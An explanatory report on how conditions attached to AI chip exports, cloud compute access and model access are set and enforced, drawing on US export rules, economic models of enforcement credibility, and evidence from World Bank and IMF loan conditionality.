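# Whether Conditions on Access to Advanced AI Chips, Computing Power and Models Are Enforced

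## What conditions on AI compute are and how they are enforced

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips that operators install by the thousand in data centres. Governments, chip sellers, data-centre owners and AI developers often give others access on conditions. A buyer may have to guard the chips against theft, for instance, keep them away from an army, or report who is using them. A condition is a requirement that a recipient must meet to gain or keep access. Enforcing it means refusing or ending access when the recipient does not meet it. Someone has to notice the breach, be willing to call it one, and then cut off valuable access.

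### Why compute can carry conditions

AI chips are expensive, and very few companies can make them. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the 2022 launch price of Nvidia's H100 chip at $34,000 and Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 66% in late 2025. Nvidia only designs its chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three firms make most of the fast memory these chips use, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the finest features onto the silicon. Huawei developed a separate manufacturing chain after US controls restricted its access to TSMC, but it accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

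Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. The supply depends on a handful of firms. Finally, a seller can withhold a physical chip from someone, but it is much harder to withhold data, algorithms or a trained model. This last property matters most to a condition-setter, the party that attaches the condition and can withhold or withdraw access, because it makes refusal possible.

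These advantages are greatest when chips are first sold. *The Closing Window* (2026), which urges governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, argues that new chips are easier to track as they enter the market if they come from few sources. Once sold, each chip is portable and worth as much as a car. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all compute in China.

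### Three ways of giving access

Export licensing has the most law behind it. An export licence is government permission for a particular export. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences and enforces export controls. According to The National Law Review, BIS licences typically specify the items, quantities, destinations, authorised end users and period of validity, along with special conditions such as reporting duties. The chip supplier applies for the licence, but the conditions can also bind others. BIS's *Issuance of licenses* requires the applicant to tell the buyer and the end users which conditions apply to them.

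How readily BIS grants a licence depends on the product, the destination and the buyer. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The Entity List names foreign parties to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries to the list, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that any factory making chips for them then needed a BIS licence before it could send them the chips.

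Many users of AI chips rent them rather than own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In this arrangement, called remote access, the customer uses the chips over a network while the owner keeps them. The owner can write conditions into the rental contract. Government conditions came later, because BIS used to advise that a firm providing computing capacity shipped nothing to the user and so fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

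A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

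A developer can also give access to a finished model. Usually the model stays on servers the developer controls, customers send it requests, and the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms. If the developer instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the recipient can copy them and the developer can't take them back. BIS added an export control on the weights of certain advanced models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It announced four months later that it would not enforce that framework, and it removed the control in the November 2026 rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out. Conditions on models now come mainly from developers' own terms.

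The three arrangements often overlap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that cloud companies host models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A single request may therefore go to a developer's model, running in another company's data centre on chips exported under a licence. The developer can cut off the user, and the data-centre owner can cut off the developer. The government that licensed the chips can block the next shipment, but this does not affect the chips already installed.

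Most of the US government's power over AI compute comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's regulations. How far the Act covers remote access is open to dispute. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought the law needed to change. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the government's other tools. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act authorises economic sanctions during an emergency. The Defense Production Act allows the president to allocate resources for national defence and to demand information from companies. The Biden administration used it to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests (Congress had at that point extended the Act only to September 2025). Agencies can also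 attach conditions to federal contracts, and perhaps to grants. Bullock and colleagues concluded that a comprehensive licensing system for advanced AI would still need new legislation.

### What the conditions require

A single product can carry several kinds of condition. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists those for exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China. An applicant must show that the computing power it sends will not exceed 50% of what goes to US customers for use in the United States. It must also confirm that no chips will reach restricted military or weapons-related users, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and list any intended remote users in certain countries. In other deals, the United States has tied chips for the Gulf to investment.

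| Content | Example | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The buyer sets up screening of its customers, then keeps doing it | Prior action, then continuing duty |
| Permitted use | No military or weapons-related work on the chips | Continuing duty |
| Reporting | The buyer names its remote users | Prior action; continuing if the list must stay current |
| Investment | The buyer puts an agreed sum into US data centres | Either, depending on the deal |
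| Payment | An exporter pays a fine in order to keep its licence | Usually a deadline during the licence |
| Safety practice | A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it | Prior action, repeated for each model |

A prior action is a condition that the recipient must meet before access or payment begins. It is the easier kind to enforce, because whoever sets the condition can withhold everything it promised until the recipient complies. A continuing duty lasts as long as the access does, so someone has to monitor compliance throughout.

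Prior actions and continuing duties are easy to confuse in practice. An applicant who signs a statement that no chips will reach a military user has completed a prior action, but the statement is about future conduct. BIS relies on what applicants tell it when it grants licences, and a statement that is true on the day of signing is no evidence about the following year. One remedy is to divide the delivery into tranches, which the condition-setter releases separately, and to check compliance with the continuing duty before each release.

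### Four steps, and one invented licence

Enforcement takes four steps. Whoever sets the condition states it clearly enough that a breach can be recognised, observes what the recipient does, decides whether that is a breach, and, if it is, withholds or withdraws access.

Suppose BIS allows an American supplier to sell 10,000 H100s, worth $340 million at the launch price, to a data-centre company in a third country. The supplier will ship them in four tranches of 2,500. The chips must stay at one site, no company headquartered in China may use them remotely, and the buyer must send BIS a list of its customers every three months. After the third tranche, the buyer quietly moves 300 chips to a building across the border. This move is diversion, the transfer of an exported item to an unauthorised user, place or purpose.

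Conditions can fail at the drafting stage. If the licence requires only that the chips "remain under the buyer's control", the buyer can say that they still do. The ban on Chinese users is similarly weak if it leaves out foreign subsidiaries and middlemen. BIS has had this problem with its real rules. In May 2026 it published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to clarify that a requirement dating from November 2023 covered Chinese-headquartered firms even when they were located elsewhere. In November it went further, declaring that the existing rule on exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters had always applied where such a firm was the main remote user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments of this kind contestable.

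Even when the condition is clear, BIS still has to find out about the 300 chips. It can carry out a post-shipment verification, in which inspectors check after delivery that an exported item is where it should be and, as far as they can see, is being used as agreed. BIS (2020) amended the regulations to refer to its authority to do this abroad. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random from the 7,500 delivered and ask to see those chips, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one missing. If they pick ten, the chance is about one in three. If the buyer chooses which racks they see, inspectors learn very little from the visit.

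Counting chips also does not show who is using them remotely. For that, BIS depends largely on records that the data centre itself keeps. The November rule makes exporters ask for these records. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customer checks, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead.

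If the inspectors do find the gap, the buyer might say that the 300 chips are away for repair and produce an invoice. Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the buyer, and whether sending chips to a repair shop counts as removing them from the site. The evidence may be thin, or two agencies may disagree, and the fourth tranche may ship before anyone decides. Rules can shorten the dispute by setting the burden of proof in advance. Under the November rule, as Holland & Knight reads it, BIS will presume that an exporter knew of the restricted use if the data centre does not provide sufficient information.

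If BIS finds a breach, it has ample formal powers to respond. It can revise, suspend or revoke any licence under eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, and it can temporarily deny a firm's export privileges to prevent an imminent violation. An older text of the regulation, in LegalFix's *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, lets BIS revoke a licence without notice and order back a shipment already in transit. BIS can also impose a fine and, for up to two years, make its payment a condition of keeping a licence.

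The effect of these powers depends on how much the supplier has yet to deliver. Revoking the hypothetical licence after the third tranche stops the remaining 2,500 chips, but the 7,200 still at the site keep running and the other 300 are already across the border. If the supplier had shipped all 10,000 at once, BIS could only have threatened to restrict future sales. BIS is in much the same position with data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when the November rule came out. They have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS may also choose not to revoke a licence, because doing so would lose an American company a sale or offend an ally.

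Access continues if any of the four steps fails. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, access stops after about 41% of breaches.

### Four outcomes

Most of these failures look like compliance from outside, because the chips still arrive and run. There are four possible outcomes. First, the recipient may meet the condition. Second, it may breach the condition and lose access. Third, it may breach the condition but keep access, either because the condition-setter grants a waiver (a formal decision to go ahead although the condition is unmet) or because it does not pursue the breach. Fourth, nobody may know whether the condition was met, because no one checked or because the check could not have revealed a breach.

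If an agency has never revoked a licence, its recipients may be honest, or it may be tolerating breaches or not looking for them. Buyers can also lose access without having broken any condition, because the government has changed its policy rather than enforced it. In April 2025, for example, the US government extended its controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and it partly loosened the rules later that year, according to Epoch AI.

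Unchecked cases can greatly change the estimated share of breaches that BIS has acted on. Suppose there are 100 licences. Recipients meet the conditions of 60, BIS finds breaches of another 15 and ends access in five of those cases, and nobody has checked the remaining 25. BIS has then acted on a third of the breaches it knows about. If all 25 unchecked recipients are also in breach, it has acted on five out of 40, or 12.5%. In both cases, 95 licences are still running.

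## Why the party that sets a condition may not enforce it

A recipient that expects to keep its access after a breach has little reason to comply. Its choice depends on how likely a cut-off seems, how much it would lose from one and how much it could gain by breaching. The party that sets the condition must separately decide whether ending access is worth what it would lose by doing so, and the recipient can often guess that decision in advance.

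### When compliance pays

Let p be the chance that someone sees a breach, and s the chance that the condition-setter then ends access. L is what the recipient would lose along with its access, and G is what it would gain from the breach. A recipient that weighs only expected gains and losses complies if

p × s × L ≥ G

The idea comes from the economics of crime, where Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) describes a would-be offender who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Becker used a single probability, that of conviction. Access conditions require two, the chance that a breach is detected and the chance that a detected breach is punished, because the party that sets a condition can detect a breach and choose not to punish it.

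Suppose a data-centre company would earn $100 million by moving some chips to an unauthorised buyer, and would lose $1 billion if its access ended. Inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting the move (p = 0.3). If the company thinks the condition-setter acts on one in five of the breaches it detects (s = 0.2), the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $60 million, which is less than the gain, so the company does better by breaching. At s = 0.5 the expected loss is $150 million, and the company does better by complying. Its best choice changes at s = 1/3, where the expected loss equals the gain.

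Better inspection can make up for some reluctance to act. At s = 0.2, complying becomes the better choice once inspectors spot half of all breaches. But at s = 0, the expected loss from a breach is zero even if inspectors spot every one.

Threatening a bigger penalty may not help either. If the condition-setter doubles L to 2,000 but s falls from 0.5 to 0.15 because the penalty is so drastic, the expected loss is 90 and the breach is profitable again. L also shrinks as deliveries proceed. Once the company holds chips worth 900 of the 1,000 and nobody can take them back, it would lose only 100 even if a cut-off were certain, which is no more than it gains from the breach. Delivering the chips in instalments keeps more of L at stake.

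### When enforcement pays

Ending access rarely undoes a breach. Its main benefit is the effect on other recipients, who learn that the threat was real. The condition-setter therefore gains from a cut-off if

n × v > C

where n is the number of other recipients whose compliance depends on the decision, v is the value of each one's compliance, and C is the cost of cutting this recipient off.

If cutting off a recipient costs the condition-setter 300 and each other recipient's compliance is worth 50, enforcement breaks even when there are six other recipients. With ten, it protects 500 and is worth its cost, but with four it protects only 200, and the condition-setter does better to let the breach pass.

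FEE recounts an example of this from the economist James Buchanan. A teacher who raises one complaining student's grade makes the easier choice for the moment, but more students will then complain.

The two inequalities can be combined. The recipient seldom knows exactly what a cut-off would cost the condition-setter. Suppose it knows only that this cost, C, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000. With ten other recipients, the condition-setter acts whenever C is below 500, so s = 0.5. With four, it acts only when C is below 200, so s = 0.2. These are the two values of s in the data-centre example, so the company complies if ten other recipients are watching and breaches if four are.

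But the others have to be watching. If each of the ten has only a 50% chance of hearing that the condition-setter tolerated a breach, enforcement protects 250 on average, less than the 300 it costs. A condition-setter that can keep a breach quiet therefore has less reason to punish it.

### What makes a cut-off expensive

The most direct cost of enforcing a condition is lost sales. A supplier gives up its own revenue, while a government takes revenue from a company that can lobby against the decision. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) describes a similar imbalance in aid. Consultants and suppliers who earn money from aid projects have direct influence on politicians in the donor country, while the intended beneficiaries live abroad and cannot vote there. When chips are scarce, a supplier may lose less by refusing a sale, because it can sell the withheld chips to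 the next buyer in the queue.

A government that cuts off an ally may also lose that ally's cooperation on unrelated matters, such as military bases or trade. Disconnecting a data centre because it secretly serves one barred company also interrupts service to all its other customers, which may include hospitals or public agencies that the party that set the condition wants to protect.

Both inequalities change if the recipient can turn to a rival supplier. If the rival can replace 600 of the 1,000 that the data-centre company would lose, L falls to 400. At p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the expected loss is then 60, which is less than the company gains from breach. C also rises, because a condition-setter that enforces loses a customer, and perhaps influence, to the rival. The size of these effects depends on how much the rival can supply. Huawei, for example, made only a small share of AI chips in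 2025.

Even friendly condition-setters can weaken one another's enforcement. Svensson reports that the median aid-receiving country had 23 official donors in 2000, and argues that each donor tends to ignore how its decisions affect the others' work. In the example with ten other recipients, suppose that half of the 500 that enforcement protects goes to a second condition-setter. Enforcement would then cost the first condition-setter 300 but protect only 250 for it, so it does nothing, even though the 500 protected for the two together exceeds the cost.

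### Pressure to disburse

So far this section has treated the party that sets a condition as a single decision-maker. In practice an official decides whether to enforce it, and what the official stands to gain or lose may be quite different from what the institution does. Officials in aid agencies, for example, are often under pressure to pay out the budget even if the recipient has not met the conditions.

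Svensson traces the pressure to taxpayers in donor countries, who can see how much their government spends on aid but have no direct experience of a school or clinic abroad. Politicians therefore compete over the size of the budget, and agencies judge their staff by whether they spend it. At Sida, the Swedish aid agency, only 2% of interviewed staff said that promotion depended on how well a person's past projects had performed. Many of its country departments paid out as much as 40% of the year's money in the last two months of the budget cycle. Svensson quotes a former chief economist of the agency, who explained that unspent money might lead to a smaller allocation the following year. By the time anyone evaluated a project, most of the people responsible for it had moved to other posts. An official who stopped a payment would thus face the drawbacks immediately, while the benefit of a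 tougher reputation would go mostly to successors.

The budget process makes this worse. A parliament or head office usually assigns money to a country or project first, and a different official decides later whether to release it. By then the money typically has no other use, so the official gains nothing by withholding it. *Why conditional aid does not work* (Svensson, 2003) concludes that a conditional aid contract is not credible if the real aim of the donor's staff is to spend the budget, and its data on 200 loan programmes fit that view. The paper proposes committing the money to a group of countries instead and dividing it according to their relative performance, so that an official who withholds money from one country can give it to another.

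If their pay depends on revenue, sales staff at chip exporters and cloud providers are under pressure to sell, much as aid officials are under pressure to spend their budgets. But other buyers are waiting for chips, so chips withheld from one buyer can go to another, as aid can within Svensson's group of countries.

### A threat worth making but not worth carrying out

With four other recipients, the condition-setter is still right to threaten a cut-off. It loses nothing by making the threat, and a recipient that believes the threat will comply. But after a breach, the condition-setter would lose 300 by carrying out the threat and protect only 200. A condition-setter that always does what is best at the time will back down, and a recipient that foresees this will ignore the threat.

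Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan at the outset is no longer the best choice when the time comes to act on it. In the classic analysis, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that policymakers will choose in the same way later. They show that such a policy usually produces a worse result than a rule fixed in advance.

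One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees to protect the houses, they would stay away. But they know once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

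The problem in this example can arise even when the government is sensible and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that policymakers know the effects of their actions, including those far in the future. In their two-period version, people act first, partly on what they expect the government to do in the second period. The best plan therefore accounts for how second-period policy changes first-period behaviour. By the second period, that behaviour has already happened, so a government choosing again ignores this effect. Its choice matches the best plan only if people did not respond to the expected policy, or if their response made no difference to the goal.

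Patents show that a government can sometimes keep to a policy it will later have reason to drop. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is efficient. Hardly anyone proposes this, because inventors would expect it and invent less. Governments set the length of patents in advance instead of deciding, invention by invention, whether protection is still useful.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

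Cutting off a recipient can hurt the party that set the condition even if that party loses no money, because it wants the recipient to do well. Buchanan analysed this case in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975), which the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. A Samaritan can help someone or refuse, and the other person can work more or less. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's payoffs, which rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Samaritan's ranking first in each pair.

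| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does. Helping gives the Samaritan 4 instead of 2 if the recipient works more, and 3 instead of 1 if the recipient works less. The recipient knows this and works less, which gives the recipient 4 instead of 3. The Samaritan ends up with 3, although it wanted the outcome that would have given it 4.

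Sescon points out that moving first does not solve the Samaritan's problem. If the Samaritan helps first, the recipient still works less. If the Samaritan refuses first, the recipient works more, but the Samaritan gets only 2. A binding rule to aid the recipient only if it works would help. The recipient would then choose between 3 for working and 1 for idling, and would work. But the rule is time-inconsistent, because if the recipient tests it by idling, the Samaritan gets 1 by enforcing it and 3 by giving aid anyway.

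Buchanan thought that people had become too soft to accept this short-run pain. According to ProMarket, he wanted Samaritans to show "strategic courage" and saw refusing help as an investment in the recipient's later behaviour. He applied the same reasoning to property rights. An owner won't enforce a right if they would spend more on enforcing it than a violation costs them, so violators can carry on without fear.

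Buchanan also described a passive version of the dilemma, in which the Samaritan would rather not help a person who is working but will help one who is not, so the person may stop working to get help. Foreign aid can have the same effect. *Samaritan's Dilemma, Time-Inconsistency and Foreign Aid* (Kumar, 2014) reviews a two-period model by Lindbeck and Weibull. The recipient country decides how much to save in the first period, and the donor, which cares about the recipient's welfare as well as its own, decides how much to give in the second. The more the recipient saves, the less aid it gets. Suppose the donor gives the recipient's welfare half the weight of its own, and both sides value spending logarithmically, so that each extra 1% is worth the same to them. With the donor's own savings fixed, a recipient that saves another $3 receives $2 less in aid. The recipient therefore saves too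 little, and the donor gives more than it would have promised if it could have fixed the amount beforehand. Both would be better off if the donor could commit beforehand to the amount it ends up giving, because the recipient would then save more. The donor cannot easily punish the recipient for saving too little, since any punishment that hurts the recipient also hurts the donor.

Attaching conditions to aid is not enough to solve this problem, as Svensson (1997) shows in *When is foreign aid policy credible*. If donors give according to need, a government that reduces poverty can expect less aid, so it makes little effort to do so. A condition changes this only if the donor can commit to paying more when the government performs well than when it performs badly. Otherwise, when a government fails to meet the conditions, the donor sees that the country's people are still poor and pays anyway.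 In another version of the paper, Svensson calls the aid contract that other economists had proposed "not time-consistent".

Another approach is to make it easier for the recipient to comply. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* models a donor and a recipient that each try to get as much as possible out of the aid and its conditions. The model predicts that recipients will generally breach conditions without penalty unless someone compensates the people who lose from the reforms, or the reforms turn out to work. Either exception reduces G, so even a weak threat may be enough to secure compliance.

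### Binding oneself in advance

Sescon describes two common remedies for the Samaritan's dilemma, both close to Buchanan's own. The giver can announce in advance a rule that help will end if the recipient breaks the agreement, or can delegate the decision to an agent instructed to follow such a rule. Schmidtchen, in *To Help or not to Help*, argues that the dilemma is basically a problem of time inconsistency and that only delegation solves it. He finds that neither punishment over repeated encounters nor a change in the order of moves works.

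Schmidtchen is more pessimistic about repeated punishment than the inequality n × v > C would suggest, but reputation does have a known weakness. Suppose a condition-setter deals with recipients one after another, and everyone knows which will be the last. If v = 50 and C = 300, it has no reason to cut anyone off once six or fewer remain. Those six know this and breach, whatever happened to earlier recipients. Cutting off the recipient before them therefore deters nobody, so it isn't worth doing either, and the same argument applies back to the first recipient. The argument fails if nobody knows when the series will end, or if recipients suspect that the condition-setter minds the cost less than it appears to.

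Delegation gives the decision to someone who loses less by enforcing the condition (a smaller C). Svensson suggests giving part of the aid budget to an international agency that is less averse to poverty than the donor, because such an agency would find it easier to refuse a government that had not reformed. In his model, this may leave all parties better off, including the recipient. The arrangement depends on the donor leaving the agency alone. If a minister can overrule the agency whenever a refusal becomes painful, the recipient will consider only how much a refusal would hurt the minister.

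### Where the model fits badly

It is often unclear whether a condition has been breached, and the inequalities leave this out. In the invented chip licence, the buyer said the missing 300 chips were away for repair. If other recipients cannot tell whether that was true, they learn little from seeing the buyer keep its licence, and v falls. An unclear condition is therefore both harder to monitor and less worth enforcing.

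A recipient may also try to comply and fail. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, separates governments that are unwilling to reform from those that are unable to. He accepts that conditions on aid will not produce lasting reform in an unwilling country, but finds that aid has had some good effects on policy. If a recipient is unsure whether it can comply, its incentive to try depends on how much trying reduces the risk of a cut-off. In the earlier example with p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, a recipient in breach has a 15% chance of losing access. If trying to comply costs 100 and fails four times in ten, a recipient that tries still has a 6% chance of losing access. Trying therefore lowers its expected loss by only 90, so it does better not to try. Sending engineers to help may then achieve more than a stronger threat. But if the condition-setter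 excuses every honest failure, recipients that never tried will claim that they did.

Some recipients would comply without any threat. Sescon argues that the Samaritan's dilemma arises when help replaces the recipient's own effort, but not when the two work together. In his example, a farmer who receives more food than the household lacks cuts the working day from four hours to two, while a farmer with spare land who receives a tractor and training raises it to eight. Many security conditions on chips are probably more like the tractor example, since a data-centre company has its own reasons to prevent theft. The company has less reason to obey a ban on profitable customers, because it would lose revenue.

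Finally, the condition-setter may not care much whether the recipient complies. Buchanan's dilemma exists only because the Samaritan is unhappy to see the recipient idle, as ProMarket notes, and a Samaritan who just enjoys giving has no dilemma. Similarly, a government may attach a condition mainly to reassure its legislature or voters that a sale is safe, a benefit it gets as soon as it announces the condition. If few people at home will ever learn whether the recipient complied, v is close to zero and the government has almost no reason to enforce. Recipients can keep up the appearance of compliance by producing paperwork. Svensson cites a World Bank study which found that countries required to write poverty-reduction strategies had focused more on completing the documents, which gave them access to money, than on improving how they governed.

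## World Bank and IMF loans paid out when conditions were unmet

Since 1980 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have made hundreds of loans to governments that promised policy changes in return. The World Bank lends for development, and the IMF lends to countries running short of foreign currency. Both can stop paying if a government breaks its promises, and economists have checked across dozens of countries whether they stopped. The IMF, at least, often does. But payments resumed sooner for African governments with a powerful ally abroad, and many borrowers have met their conditions on paper while changing little.

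### How a lender pays, excuses or stops

A World Bank project loan pays for a specific project, such as a road. A policy loan goes into the government's general budget once the government has carried out agreed policy actions, according to the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. The Evaluation Cooperation Group (2023), a network of development banks' evaluators, reports that policy loans typically made up between a quarter and a third of the Bank's commitments over about 15 years, and as much as 40% during major crises. The Bank usually paid out early policy loans in two or three tranches, and the loan agreement set out at the start what the government had to do before each payment.

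The IMF divides its loans into more instalments. *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) describes the procedure. The Executive Board, which represents the member governments, approves a programme and releases the first instalment. IMF staff then review the country's progress every three or six months, depending on the kind of loan. Staff cannot complete a review while a binding condition is unmet. For non-binding conditions, they judge whether the country has made enough progress.

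Suppose a government has accepted a binding condition to keep its deficit below 4% of national income, but runs a deficit of 5%. IMF staff may recommend a waiver. If the Board grants it, the review is completed and the IMF pays the tranche despite the unmet condition. (The Board decides this case by case, whereas some US laws specify in advance who may waive a condition.) Without a waiver, the review stalls and the government cannot draw more money. The government may later agree on new measures with the staff and resume the programme, or the programme may end.

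IMF payments stop unless somebody acts to continue them. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, points out that most suspensions happen automatically, without discussion by the Board or senior management. But the Board must approve a resumption, and it may soften the conditions when it does. A friendly government on the Board therefore has its best chance to help the borrower after the suspension.

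### World Bank payments and votes at the United Nations

*The political economy of conditionality* (Kilby, 2009) looked for political favouritism in the World Bank's payments to 97 countries between 1984 and 2005. People had long suspected such favouritism, and Kilby quotes the economist Ravi Kanbur, who asked what besides pressure from the United States and France could explain the repeated payments to Zaire and Senegal, which kept breaching their conditions.

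Kilby used inflation and exchange rates to judge compliance because they were available for most countries. Data on each tranche's conditions and what the government had done by the day of payment would have been ideal, but they were not public. Policy loans often required governments to control their deficits, which can cause inflation, and to devalue their currencies. High inflation, or a currency that had not fallen, therefore suggested that a government was not complying.

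Kilby measured friendship with the United States by votes in the UN General Assembly the year before. For each vote, a country scored 1 for voting with the United States, 0 for voting against it and 0.5 if either abstained or was absent. It counted as a friend if its average score was higher on the votes the US State Department considered important than on all votes. A country that scored 0.30 overall but 0.45 on important votes was a friend, while one that scored 0.60 overall and 0.55 on important votes was not. The measure is meant to pick out countries that made concessions to the United States, whether or not they usually agreed with it.

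Kilby then compared different years within each country, allowing for how much the Bank had committed to lend. In countries that were not US friends, the Bank paid out $16 million less when inflation was 20 percentage points higher, a drop of about 13% from the typical $119 million a year. These countries also received less when they did not devalue. Among US friends, neither inflation nor the exchange rate had any detectable link to payments. The Bank seems to have held countries to these conditions mainly if they had made no concessions to Washington.

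The pattern holds within sub-Saharan Africa and in both halves of the period, although after 1994 countries friendly with the US also lost some money if they failed to devalue. It disappears for countries with no active policy loan, so a general reluctance to pay badly run governments probably does not explain it. Kilby also looked for signs that the lender pays out of compassion, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma. Poverty, civil war and deaths in natural disasters had almost no bearing on payments, given the size of the commitments.

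Kilby calls the evidence indirect. Inflation can rise for reasons outside a government's control, and the payment figures combine policy loans with project loans. US friends make up 87% of the observations, so the evidence that the Bank enforced its conditions on anyone comes from only about 140 country-years. Friends may also have had easier conditions, though Kilby doubts that this could explain the whole difference.

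### Who got back on track in Africa

Stone asked a similar question about the IMF, using monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. At the time there were two rival explanations for weak enforcement. The first was that IMF staff like to lend, and the rich countries that supply the money do too little to restrain them. If so, enforcement should be strictest for the borrowers that rich countries care about most, because rich countries watch those cases closely. Stone suspected the second, that rich countries were intervening to protect their friends. In that case, enforcement should be weakest for those same borrowers.

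Stone measured how long a country went without IMF money after its programme went off track. Countries with close ties to a major donor waited much less time, even after allowing for economic policy and domestic politics.

| Tie to a donor | Best estimate of the effect | Smallest effect, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most US aid, compared with least | Suspension of under 6 months instead of almost 24 | 4.7 months shorter |
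| Member of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guarantees | Almost 17 months shorter | 6 months shorter |
| Member of the Commonwealth | About a year shorter | 2 weeks shorter |

Suspensions were also at least seven months shorter for the countries that voted most like France at the UN than for those that voted least like it. French and British aid made no clear difference, and neither did voting with the United States.

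Economic performance had little effect on how long a suspension lasted. Central-bank reserves are among the IMF's most common criteria, and a steep fall in them made a suspension more likely but did not predict when lending would resume. Stone concludes that the IMF suspends programmes for technical reasons and resumes them for political ones. Pakistan, which was outside the sample, is an example. It lost access to IMF money after testing a nuclear weapon and regained it after agreeing to help the United States against the Taliban in 2001, though its economic management was poor throughout.

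A government has less to lose from a breach if the suspension will be short, so protected countries should breach more often. This fits the evidence on US aid, where countries that received none kept their programmes on track at least nine months longer than Egypt did when its US aid was at its peak. The estimates for French and British ties are too imprecise to show whether those countries had more frequent suspensions. But franc zone members' programmes did not stay on track for longer, which counts against the explanation that their suspensions were short simply because they ran better policies.

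Donors might defend their interference by saying that suspending an IMF programme could bring down a fragile government. Stone found no sign that coup attempts were rarer when a country's programme was in good standing, but cabinet governments did last at least four months longer. Their leaders therefore had good reason to comply, and good reason to ask a patron for help when they had not complied.

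### Over half of IMF programmes stalled

Stone's results concern how soon the IMF forgives a breach, and they don't show that it usually ignores one. Reinsberg and colleagues traced 668 programmes approved between 1980 and 2009. Of these, 371 (56%) stalled over compliance problems, and 241 of them never resumed. *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, by the same researchers (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis), extended the data to 763 programmes up to 2015 and counted 512 interruptions (67%), of which 291 were permanent. The larger dataset has only 95 more programmes but 141 more interruptions, so the researchers must have classified some of the earlier programmes differently. On either count, most programmes stalled at some point.

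However, these figures do not measure the share of breaches that the IMF punished. If the Board waives every unmet condition, the review goes ahead and no interruption appears in the data, so governments probably missed binding conditions in more than 56% of programmes. Some interruptions were also not punishments. Reinsberg and colleagues cite an earlier study of 51 interruptions, which attributed 33 to governments that had strayed from agreed policies, ten to the breakdown of a government and eight to disagreements about future reforms.

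#### Too many conditions

Reinsberg and colleagues argue that the IMF itself causes many of these failures by asking for too much. The department responsible for a region drafts each programme and usually knows what the government can manage. Departments that specialise in particular policies then add their own conditions. Staff would rather accept these than take a disagreement to senior management, where it might hurt their reputations. The Board approves most programmes with little scrutiny. The staff who designed a programme lose little if it later collapses, and a former head of IMF missions told the researchers that "internally we do not play the blame game".

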